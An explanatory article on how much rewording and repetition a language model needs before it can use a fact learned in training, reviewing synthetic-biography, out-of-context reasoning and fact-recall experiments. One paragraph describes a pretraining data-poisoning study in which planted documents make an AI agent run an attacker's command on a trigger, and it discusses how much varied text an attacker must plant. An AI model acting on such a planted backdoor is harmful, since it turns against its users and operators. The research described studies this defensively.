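# How much rewording and repetition a language model needs before it can use a stated fact

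## What is the difference between storing a fact and being able to use it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. It also stores many facts from that writing, but not all of them are equally usable. A model can reproduce a sentence from its training text word for word and still give a wrong answer to a simple question about what the sentence states. Researchers study this gap mostly with invented facts that appear only in sentences they wrote themselves, so a model that answers correctly more often than chance must be drawing on those sentences.

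Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, made up seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". No Pangolin chatbot exists. Five tests, in roughly rising order of difficulty, measure what a model can do with that sentence after training on it:

| Test | Example of a prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
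| Completion | "The Pangolin chatbot answers in" | "German" |
| Rewording | "Which language does Pangolin use in its replies?" | "German" |
| Reversal | "Which chatbot gives its answers in German?" | "Pangolin" |
| Consequence | "Could a tourist who reads only Spanish follow Pangolin's replies?" | "No" |
| Action | A request to reply as Pangolin to a question about the weather | A weather reply in German |

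In the action test, the prompt contains neither the word "German" nor a question about languages. The model has to behave as the description says, and in the chatbot experiments it did so only when the training text included reworded descriptions. Using a fact from training when nothing in the prompt states it is called out-of-context reasoning.

A model that passes the completion test has stored the fact. Extraction starts with the rewording test, where the model must answer a question worded differently from the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made the same distinction in *Physics of Language Models*. In their example, a model may correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" They then produced this failure using 100,000 synthetic biographies.

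*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) divides the scale differently, using five types of question about facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Recall and paraphrase questions ask for the fact itself. An application question asks how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. A composition question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which also requires knowing that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. A counterfactual question contrasts the fact with the behaviour of ordinary metals. The last three types all fall under the consequence test.

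### How a sentence gets into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual name may take several. Training consists of next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program computes a loss from the probability of the token that really does follow. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the loss is

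L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t. Suppose that "German" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 1% after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", that position adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At 99% it adds about 0.01. The program then changes the model slightly so as to lower the loss, and moves on to more text.

That sum does not depend on how the model would answer a question that the document does not contain. A model can bring the loss on the Pangolin sentence almost to zero, and so pass the completion test, even though training on that sentence does not directly push it to pass the other four tests.

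Training changes a model's weights. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. The weights are numbers, and the model has no separate list of facts. Whatever it retains of the Pangolin sentence is spread over weights that it also uses for everything else.

Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes by far the most text and computing power. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into something like an assistant. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on additional text, usually much less than in pretraining. Developers use it in post-training, and experimenters use it to put an invented fact into a finished model with little computing power.

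An epoch is one full pass through the training text. Large pretraining runs may pass over most of their text only once, while a finetuning experiment on a few thousand sentences may run for many epochs. Findings from one setting may not hold in the other.

### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A model can also use a fact written in its prompt, the input to which it responds. Experiments in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) had already shown that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, generalize markedly differently from information in the prompt than from information learned in training.

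*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares finetuning a model on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. One dataset consisted of short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the training text always put the name before the description. The researchers finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on this text. They then tested the reverse order by supplying a description and comparing the probability the model assigned to the right name with those of three wrong ones. Random guessing would score 25%, but the finetuned model scored close to zero because it always assigned higher probabilities to names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, and those belonged to other celebrities. When the whole dataset was in the prompt instead, the model's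 score was nearly perfect.

The model could therefore carry out the reversal when the statement was in its prompt, but not from what it had learned in finetuning. Lampinen and colleagues found that the prompt had a smaller advantage over finetuning with nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and hardly any on their hardest questions, which were about categories for which the training text gave only one fact. They also found that a finetuned model did somewhat better than chance on simple syllogisms, perhaps because some valid inferences match word associations. A model may therefore do better on consequences than on reversals, so the order of the five tests is only a rough guide.

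Experimenters can also put the fact in the prompt to estimate the highest score they should expect from training. In the main evaluation by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model gave an acceptable answer to 4% of questions about the invented facts, and to 91% once the prompt stated the fact. A score well below 91% after training suggests a problem with how the fact entered the weights, because the model can answer most of the questions when the fact is in the prompt.

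### Kinds of training text

A declarative statement, or description, is a claim that something is true, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German." A demonstration is an example of the behaviour itself, such as a chat in which the assistant replies in German to a question about train times and nobody mentions the language.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording. An exact repeat is an exposure with the same text as an earlier one. A restatement is new text that carries the same fact; it may change the wording, order, direction or genre, or draw out a consequence. A paraphrase is a restatement that changes the wording but keeps the content. Training on one sentence for five epochs gives five exposures, four of which are exact repeats, while training on five differently worded sentences for one epoch gives five exposures and no exact repeats. Readers cannot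 see this difference in studies that report only the number of exposures.

Data poisoning is the planting of text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents that led an AI agent to run an attacker's command when a certain trigger appeared. The poison rate (the planted share of all training tokens) was at most 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. How much text an attacker must plant depends on how varied the wording has to be before the model can use a fact. The attacker needs little effort if copies of one sentence are enough, but must write many different documents and get them all into the corpus if the model can't use the fact without them.

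### An early test with birthplaces

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues asked whether language models could replace knowledge bases, which are structured databases of facts. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, gave two requirements for this: a model must store many facts, and users must be able to query those facts in ordinary language.

Models met the storage requirement easily. Heinzerling and Inui took facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and wrote each as a sentence using one fixed template per relation, such as "S was born in O", where S is a person and O is a place. They trained each model until it could fill in the missing O or stopped improving. One transformer memorised 10 million such statements with 90% accuracy. In another series of models, the number of facts a model could hold grew roughly in proportion to its size.

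They tested the second requirement with a smaller, more careful experiment, and distinguished three possible outcomes in advance. Under rote memorisation, the model would fail after even a small change to the query. Under generic association, it would link a person to a place and ignore the verb, so "Barack Obama" would lead it to produce "Hawaii" in any sentence. Under fact memorisation, it would have stored the fact in a form general enough to recall from many different wordings.

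A model that relies on a generic association between a person and a place can ignore the verb and still appear to understand paraphrases. To control for this, Heinzerling and Inui trained a model on 100,000 birthplace statements and 100,000 control facts of the form "S died in O" about the same people. Albert Einstein, for example, was paired with both Ulm and Princeton, so the model had to use the verb to choose between them. They used RoBERTa-base, which was already pretrained on ordinary text, and it memorised the 200,000 statements with 98% accuracy.

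They then asked for the same birthplaces in other wordings, with 100,000 queries for each wording. Adding an ellipsis lowered accuracy from 98% to 95%, and adding an exclamation mark lowered it by eight points. Accuracy fell much further when the words themselves changed. The model correctly answered 35% of queries built on "S, who is from O", 32% of those in question form and 20% of those built on "S is from O". Accuracy was between 3% and 13% for the remaining wordings, which included sentences that gave the birthplace in brackets after the name and sentences that also mentioned the person's death.

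The researchers checked whether the failures followed a pattern by measuring how far the model's internal representation of each new wording was from that of the original. Distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.68, so the model produced the memorised fact less often when the two representations were further apart.

A little further training recovered much of the lost accuracy. After finetuning on 5 to 50 statements in the new wording, the model handled the closer variants well, and up to 500 statements brought its accuracy on the more distant ones to 90%. A few hundred examples cannot have taught the model 100,000 birthplaces, so most of the facts must have been in the weights before finetuning, though the model could not retrieve them with the new wording. The same network without pretraining did much worse, and its accuracy on the least similar wordings stayed between 1% and 4% even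 after 500 examples.

Heinzerling and Inui took this contrast as evidence that pretraining enables a model to handle paraphrased queries. That is plausible, but they used real facts, and RoBERTa's pretraining text may already have included some of the birthplaces in other words. Using invented facts would rule this out. A few of the errors may also be reasonable readings of the query, since "is from" is only loosely equivalent to "was born in". RoBERTa also differs from today's chatbots in that it fills in a blank using the words on both sides, while they predict the next token from the text before it. Finally, the experiment used only one wording of each fact in training, so it could not show whether more wordings would have helped.

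### The gap in current models

Newer models remain sensitive to wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on questions such as the capital of a country, with a false statement about it in the prompt. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points. One possible reason is that the same fact can depend on different weights in different tasks, as *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found by analysing models' inner workings.

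O'Neill and colleagues measured the difference between having a fact and using it by grading every answer twice. Strict grading accepted only the conclusion that the question called for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that contained the relevant fact but didn't reach that conclusion. For example, a model that was asked about the vessel of liquid nitrogen and replied only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C would pass the lenient grade and fail the strict one. After training on one statement in two fixed formats, Qwen3 models scored 26 to 28 points higher on lenient than on strict grading. After training on 24 varied examples of each fact, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

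Their study also shows that a model can lose the ability to use a fact while keeping much of its trace. They taught a model twenty invented facts one after another, using repeated statements of each, and then tested it again on the earlier ones. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, but the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in the original training. Most of the wrong answers, 225 out of 327, contained material from a fact the model had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they did not show that the lost answers could be recovered, and that the probability of a single sentence per fact is weak evidence of how much remains.

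## Can a model recite a text perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it?

Heinzerling and Inui used an already pretrained model and only one wording of each training statement. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li instead trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, and controlled how many different ways the biographies stated each fact. A model trained on a single biography of each person could reproduce the biographies almost without error, yet it correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about people who had not appeared in its training questions.

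### A hundred thousand invented people

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers drew the first five at random and independently, with 200 cities and 300 universities to choose from, for example. A model can't guess a person's university from their birthplace, so it has to learn it from that person's biography. The place of work is the city where the employer has its headquarters, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park.

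Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and is about 73 tokens long. Each sentence uses one of roughly 50 templates for its attribute, so one person "was born on" a certain date while another "came into this world on" a certain date. Only the first sentence gives the person's full name; the others use a pronoun. The basic version of the dataset has one biography per person, with the attributes always in the order listed above.

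Even this basic dataset is quite varied overall. It states birthplaces in about 50 ways, but uses only one of them for each person.

The main model was a modified GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 124 million parameters, or weights. These started at random values, so the biographies were the only English the model was trained on. Pretraining ran for 80,000 steps, or about 540 passes over the basic dataset. By the end, the model predicted the attributes in the biographies with well over 99% accuracy, so it had stored the text.

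The researchers then finetuned the model on six questions about each of half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with the answer "Princeton, NJ". They tested it on the same six questions about the other half. The model had read these people's biographies too, but had never seen a question about them. Finetuning could thus teach it what the questions meant and what form the answers took, without revealing any of the test answers.

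### Five biographies instead of one

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with several richer versions of the dataset. In one, each person had five biographies, with new templates drawn for each. In another, the six sentences stayed the same but appeared in five random orders. The model and the length of training did not change, so it still read about 540 biographies of each person, either one text 540 times or five texts about 108 times each.

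| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Approximate readings of each text | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 540 | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 108 | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 108 | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 108 | 96.6% |

The 96.6% result rules out several simple explanations for the 9.7% result. It shows that a model of this size can store the facts, that 540 exposures are enough to learn them, and that training on questions about half of the people is enough to teach the question format. The two models differed only in their pretraining text.

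Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. The model that scored 70% was trained on only one wording of each sentence, so only the text before each fact varied. In the fixed order, a person's employer always follows four other attributes, and the model can use all of them to predict it, but a question supplies only the name. With five random orders, a given fact has about a 60% chance of coming straight after the name in at least one of them, and the model then has to predict the fact from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of the models' internal states support this explanation.

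Accuracy also rose when full names replaced pronouns, and translating biographies from English into French raised it to about 40%. The gains therefore did not depend on skilful paraphrasing.

### Why the average is 9.7% when the abstract gives 0%

According to the paper's abstract, facts can be memorised without being extractable, "leading to 0% accuracy". The 9.7% figure is an average over six attributes. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. It averaged only about 5% on the other five attributes, and some of those correct answers may have been guesses. A model that always gave New York as the place of work would be right 13.7% of the time, because that share of the companies have their headquarters there.

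The model did better on birth dates because they always came first. Only the name and a few words of the template precede the date, so pretraining had already taught the model to predict it from little more than the name. But the model still got two thirds of the dates wrong, so sentence order can't be the whole explanation. Seeing a fact in only one wording seems to be a handicap even when the fact comes right after the name.

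Shuffling the sentences in each biography once reduced accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li comment only that this makes extraction harder, but the design suggests a reason. Each person still has only one biography, so no fact appears in a second context, and the birth date no longer reliably follows the name. Accuracy was 70% when each person's biography appeared in five random sentence orders, so it matters a great deal whether the order varies within the texts about one person or only between people.

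### Larger models and longer training

The failure does not seem to come from using too small a model or training it too briefly. The researchers trained a model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, on 1,350 passes over the basic dataset, and it still failed on the people in the test half. They also report similar results from a follow-up study with models of up to a billion parameters and 20 million invented people.

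Finetuning on questions may have damaged what the model had learned from the biographies, but such damage cannot explain most of the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li compared two methods of finetuning. Full finetuning adjusts every parameter, and it taught the model to answer almost every question about the people in the finetuning half, but not questions about the others. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, so it should preserve far more of what the model learned in pretraining. It improved test accuracy only slightly, across many settings.

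### Mixing the questions into pretraining

The same paper describes two ways to get correct answers about people who have only one biography each. One, which Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, is to train the model from the start on all the biographies together with the questions about half of the people. A model trained this way answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly.

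The model learned in an unusual order. It first learned the answers for the people whose questions were in the training data, and then became better at predicting those people's biographies. It took longer to learn everyone else's biographies, and it began to answer questions about them only after that. The researchers compare this to a student preparing for an exam by working through past papers. Training on the questions seems to lead the model to store facts in a form suited to answering questions, and later to store the remaining biographies in the same form.

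Mixed training as they ran it would be hard to copy in practice, because questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the training tokens for Meta's language model Llama came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Accuracy also rose with the share of questions, most clearly when the biographies were least varied. Biographies took up only a fifth of the mixed training, so in the same number of steps each one appeared about 108 times instead of 540, yet the model answered far more questions.

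Mixing also helps models that are already pretrained, not just those trained from scratch. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of more than 38 percentage points in favor of mixed over two-stage training in pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

### Learning from other people's biographies

The other solution leaves the text about a person unchanged and adds text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li invented another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, and gave each of them five biographies with varied wording and shuffled sentences. The original 100,000 kept one biography each, in a random order. The researchers trained the model on both groups and then finetuned it on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

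Variety between people did not help in the basic dataset, which never stated the same fact in two ways. The celebrities' biographies did so thousands of times, and from them the model apparently learned a way of storing facts about people that it also applied to people described only once. Restating some facts can therefore help a model use others, so a fact doesn't always need its own set of paraphrases.

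The added text helped more when it resembled the other group's biographies. The improvement was smaller when only the celebrities' biographies had their sentences shuffled, and also when only the other group's biographies repeated the full name. The researchers then replaced the celebrities' biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books, which made up half of the training sequences. The model's general command of English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about the remaining biographies.

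In large web corpora, different authors describe many of the same people, places and companies in different words. If the celebrity effect carries over, a model pretrained on such a corpus should need fewer restatements of a new fact than these small models did. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result in pretrained models. Training on five phrasings of some facts raised accuracy on other facts, stated in only one phrasing, from 0% to 97.7% for one new form of request.

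### How far the biography results reach

These models had no prior knowledge of language. A network trained only on biographies is unlikely to link "came into this world on" with "What is the birth date of" until finetuning connects them. The test with Wikipedia and books shows that adding a moderate amount of general text does not solve the problem, but it used 16 gigabytes of text and a model of about 300 million parameters, both very small by current standards.

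The templates are a less serious concern. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama write the biographies, and its text was more natural and included invented details such as hobbies and promotions. With one such biography per person, accuracy was 77.7% after mixed training, and adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. These results follow the same pattern as those with the templates, but the scores are somewhat lower.

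An answer had to match the expected one exactly, so "Princeton" without "NJ" would count as wrong. This may have lowered all the scores a little, but it can't explain the difference between 9.7% and 96.6%, since the same rule applied to both. A more important limitation is that each attribute had only one form of question, which the model had practised during finetuning, so the experiment measures extraction under favourable conditions. It does not test whether varied biographies would help a model reverse a fact, draw a consequence from it or act on it.

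The benefit of restating a fact depends on what the model is trained to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a fill-in-the-blank model of the same kind as RoBERTa, and it did well only on birth dates and majors, however varied the biographies were. They attribute this to the model learning to fill a blank from the words most closely related to it, often the adjacent ones. For example, it can recover "Bellevue" from the "WA" beside it, so it has little need to connect the city with the person.

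### Later experiments from scratch

Later parts of the Allen-Zhu and Li series take the finding for granted and draw new sentences each time a person appears in training, so they are not independent tests of it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *How do language models learn facts?*. They built their own version of the biographies and trained models with 44 million parameters from scratch. They wrote 25 templates per attribute and, for each person, used 20 in training and kept 5 for the test, which measured whether the model could supply the right attribute in a sentence form it had never seen for that person.

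When Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of templates and switched shuffling on and off, they found that random order was crucial and that the model also needed some variety in wording. This agrees with the original ranking, in which shuffling helped more than rewording. Every sentence in their dataset repeats the person's full name, so the importance of order can't be just a side effect of the pronouns in the original biographies. However, they never asked their models questions, and they ran most of their experiments only once. Their study supports the claim that varied text makes facts less dependent on the training sentence, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between 9.7% and 96.6%.

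Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, simplified the problem much further. Their "facts" are 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens, which they inserted into sequences of random filler. Ten templates determine the statistics of the filler, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both. Each fact appeared in between one and nine of the templates, with roughly the same total number of exposures in every case. They tested whether a tiny transformer could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

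When the templates put the fact tokens in different positions, the model remained largely unable to use facts that had appeared in only one or two templates, even after longer training. Its recall in the familiar templates was nearly perfect, so this is the biography failure on a smaller scale. When all ten templates put the fact tokens in the same two positions, low variety only delayed success, and the model eventually completed the facts in unfamiliar templates too. Behnia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed position, which gives the model a strong cue to where the fact is.

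That is a limited exception to the claim that a fact must appear in varied contexts, because the filler within a template was random, so a fact confined to one template did not appear in the same text every time. After about 3,000 training steps, facts that had appeared in an intermediate number of templates did best, and the most widely spread facts caught up only with longer training. More variety is therefore not always better for a fact that appears only a few times in training.

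Xu and Chen (2025) provide some theoretical support in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, a mathematical analysis of a simplified network pretrained on statements and then finetuned on questions. They show that finetuning does not have to revisit every fact, but must cover enough of the templates used for each kind of fact in pretraining. In their analysis, extraction improves when each fact appears in more templates during pretraining, and becomes harder as the total number of templates in use grows. The improvement matches the biography results. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test the predicted effect of the total number, since they kept the pool at about 50 templates per attribute throughout.

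## Why does varied wording change how a fact is stored?

In the fixed-order biographies, a model can predict a person's employer from the attributes listed before it, but a question gives only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the model therefore never has to link the employer to the name itself during training.

### An example with two people

Suppose that a model trains on these two biographies, and that each employer's name is a single token:

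- "Ilse Tate was born in Tulsa. She studied chemistry. She works for Boeing."
- "Greta Sully comes from Tulsa. She studied music. She works for Kohl's."

At Ilse's employer, the loss grows by

−log p(Boeing | Ilse Tate was born in Tulsa. She studied chemistry. She works for)

The model can make this probability high in several ways. It could use the name, giving Boeing 99% whenever the text is about Ilse Tate. It could use the subject instead, giving Boeing 99% after "chemistry" and Kohl's 99% after "music". Or it could use the phrase that introduces the birthplace, since "was born in" appears only in Ilse's biography. Each rule adds about 0.01 to the loss, so using the name doesn't give a lower loss than using either of the other cues.

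The difference appears when someone asks "Which company does Ilse Tate work for?" A model that relies on her name answers Boeing. The question mentions no subject or birthplace, so a model that relies on either can only guess between the two companies.

A second biography of Ilse could keep the order and change the words: "Ilse Tate comes from Tulsa. She majored in chemistry. She is employed by Boeing." Or it could keep the words and put the employer first: "Ilse Tate works for Boeing. She was born in Tulsa. She studied chemistry." The table shows how much each rule adds to the loss at the word "Boeing", assuming a model gives each company a 50% probability when its usual cue is missing.

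| What the model goes by | Original text | Reworded, same order | Employer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Subject | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Phrase before the birthplace | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.69 |

After rewording, the rule based on the phrase fails because it now points to Kohl's, but the rule based on the subject still works. Only the version with the employer first penalises both rules. This would explain why shuffling the sentences raised accuracy more than rewording them did.

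The real dataset offers many more such cues. The four attributes before the employer can combine in about 400 billion ways, so two of the 100,000 people will almost never share all four. The wording also provides cues. Allen-Zhu and Li used between 46 and 52 templates for each of the first four sentences, which makes 5.7 million combinations, so about 98% of people should have a combination that nobody else has. A model could in principle predict most employers from the templates alone.

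This explanation also assumes that training tends to find the rule that works across many texts. A model trained on five biographies of each person could instead learn a separate cue for each text and again bring the loss close to zero. Varied text makes this more work than learning one link from the name, which would serve all five biographies, but doesn't rule it out.

### Finding the employer inside the model

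Allen-Zhu and Li tested their explanation with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal state while leaving the model almost unchanged. Their position probe used the model's final layer just before each of the six attributes in a biography. At each of these points, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes still to come. If the model has linked the employer to the name, the classifier should be able to predict the employer before any attribute has appeared.

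In the single-biography model, the probe identified the first token of the employer's name only 1.2% to 2.4% of the time at the earlier places, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common token. Its accuracy rose to 99.5% at the word just before the employer. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was already 99.9% before the first attribute.

The versions in between fit the worked example well. With five wordings in a fixed order, a probe applied before the first attribute found the employer in only 5.5% of cases, but it found the birthplace, which comes second, after the birth date, in 45%. With one wording in five random orders, it found the employer in 97%. The model could still use earlier attributes as cues when only the wording changed, but shuffling made those cues unreliable.

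One result seems to contradict this, mainly because the employer sometimes comes first in a biography. When each person had a single biography with its attributes in random order, the probe identified the employer before the first attribute in 21.4% of cases, yet accuracy on questions fell. In a sixth of these biographies, the employer was the first attribute, so the probe was applied just before it, where it nearly always succeeds. These cases contribute about 16 of the 21.4 points. In the remaining biographies, the probe's success rate works out at about 6%, so the model had formed few links from name to employer.

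Allen-Zhu and Li also tested more directly whether the model uses one attribute to predict another. They grouped the sentences into three pairs and shuffled only the order of the pairs. The birth date therefore always came before the birthplace, the university before the major, and the employer before the place of work. The probe predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared. In this dataset, a birth date can help predict a birthplace only through the memorised biography. More biographies per person weakened this dependence but didn't remove it.

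### A probe that sees only the name

The position probe uses information from more than the name, because every position it uses comes after some of the template's words. In the single-biography model, the probe always found the birth month, although the model correctly answered only a third of the questions about birth dates. Part of the difference is that a month is easier to get right than a full date. Allen-Zhu and Li also noticed that a phrase such as "was born on" can improve the probe's accuracy. The model may have linked the date to the name and that phrase in combination, and the question uses different words.

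The second probe avoids this problem. The model receives only a person's full name between a start and an end marker, and a linear classifier predicts the person's attributes from the final layer at the end marker. Across the versions of the dataset, this probe's accuracy closely followed accuracy on questions, and the same was true for the fill-in-the-blank model.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The name-only probe and the question test measure nearly the same ability, because in both the researchers train a small addition to the model to produce an attribute when given a name. The two results should therefore be similar. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The probes show where the information is available and that varied text moves it to the name, but they don't prove that its location causes the correct answers.

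When the researchers repeated the full name in every sentence of a single, fixed-order biography, the position probe could identify the employer before the first attribute in more than half of the cases. All the old cues still preceded the employer, so the model didn't need the name any more than before to reduce its loss. Which cue a model learns must therefore depend partly on how easy the cue is to use, and repeating the name may have made it easier to use.

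The celebrity effect is a larger problem for the simple argument. The original group's biographies still contained all their shortcuts, yet probes could recover these people's attributes at their names once the training text included the celebrities. This result makes sense only if the model learns a general way of looking up facts by name and applies it even where a shortcut would work.

### Changing where the model looks

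Zucchet and colleagues found evidence that models build such a general mechanism. Their models first learned how common each attribute value was, but not which people it belonged to. Accuracy then stayed flat for a long time before the models began to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau, the models increasingly used the person's name to predict an attribute. They did this through attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much information each position takes from earlier positions.

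To test whether this change matters, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training. They then trained a new model from scratch and replaced its attention patterns with the saved ones. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau. With patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with untrained ones, probably because the early patterns focus on words that indicate the type of attribute and neglect the name. Because the experiment changed attention directly, it shows that attention to the right words speeds up learning. But it used only varied biographies, so it doesn't show that a single fixed text prevents the right attention from forming.

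Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, tested the shortcut more directly by disrupting it without rewording anything. They finetuned Llama 2 models on Wikipedia summaries of 2,385 films and on questions about most of those films, then tested the models on questions about others in the set. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9% of the questions about a summary's first sentence, but only 6% to 12% of those about later sentences.

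Later sentences may state harder facts, so the researchers moved the same sentence to different positions and trained a separate model for each. Accuracy on questions about the sentence fell as its position got later, although all the models could predict the full summaries almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the preceding sentences, the models predicted the moved sentence less well the later it had appeared in the training text. These models had already learned English, but they still relied on earlier text, as the shortcut argument predicts.

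Saito and colleagues then randomly replaced some of the input tokens during training but still had the model predict the original next token, which made any particular earlier word an unreliable cue. Average accuracy rose from 14.9% to 30.4%, though the model still saw only one wording of each summary. Adding four ChatGPT rewrites of every summary to ordinary training raised accuracy only to 21.9%, perhaps because the rewrites mostly kept the original order. Doubling the length of ordinary training helped mainly with the first sentence.

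These results support the explanation, with some reservations. The noise also raised accuracy on the first sentence, to 60.1%, although no sentence comes before it. Saito and colleagues suggest that a fact near the end of a long sentence suffers from the same problem, but the noise may also help more generally. Shuffling sentences helped on the film summaries but did worse than ordinary training on a set of medical texts. It also did worst of the four methods on synthetic biographies, a result the researchers attribute to insufficient training.

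Another way to break up the fixed context is to hide words. *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary next-token models with masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text. The ordinary models needed paraphrases to answer questions about their finetuning text, and the diffusion models did not. A form of finetuning that hides words largely closed this gap for the ordinary models. The need for rewording seems to come partly from how the model is trained, but it is less clear how hiding words helps. Jeon, Shin and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that learning to restore a hidden name in one position doesn't by itself explain why a model succeeds on a reversed prompt, where the name belongs in a different position.

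### Linked to the name, but how?

Even a fact that a model can retrieve from the name may be of limited use. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) distinguishes two things a model might learn from "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". One is a co-occurrence statistic, that "Copperton" tends to appear with "Andoria" and "capital". The other is a factual association, that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. Heinzerling and Inui had made a similar distinction between generic association and fact memorisation.

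The researchers made up 20 pairs of facts, each giving a country's capital and the animal that city is famous for. They wrote two kinds of training text. The narrative text stated every fact directly in ten wordings. The referencing text never put a country and its capital in the same statement. For example, a passage might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. The colours apply only within that passage, and the other cities appear as often as the right one, so counting which words occur together does not reveal the capital.

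The researchers used two ratios to tell the two kinds of learning apart. The comparison ratio is the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of a wrong city after the same words. The negation ratio is the probability of the right city after those words, divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Both ratios should be well above 1 if the model knows the fact. After narrative training, Llama 3 8B had a very high comparison ratio, but its negation ratio was almost exactly 1 (a logarithm of 0.003), because it gave the right city, "Copperton", practically the same probability with and without the "not". After referencing training, the logarithm of the negation ratio was 3.4.

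The same model then answered test questions, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Correct after narrative text | Correct after referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison using common knowledge | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Ten wordings were enough for the model to extract the fact, as the biography experiments would suggest, but not to use it reliably in reasoning. In the earlier account, the decisive step is attaching a fact to the name. Zhang, Li and Wu's results indicate that the model can do this and still lack a usable representation of the relation between the two names. But their referencing text differs from the narrative text in more than co-occurrence. Each referencing passage requires a small inference through the colours, so the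 model may also have practised combining statements. The dataset is also small, although Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

### Clearing away the shortcut

Zhang, Li and Wu also investigated which layers of the network hold the two kinds of knowledge, by undoing the changes from finetuning one layer after another and retesting the model. After narrative training, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. They concluded that the model learns co-occurrence quickly, mostly in the middle layers, and that the loss can then barely fall any further, so the slower learning of the association stops.

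They therefore used a remedy called active forgetting. They finetuned the model on the narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original values, and trained it again on the same text. The reset raised the loss, so the lower layers had something to learn again. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine two facts. For real facts recently added to Wikipedia, accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 61.3% to 66.2%.

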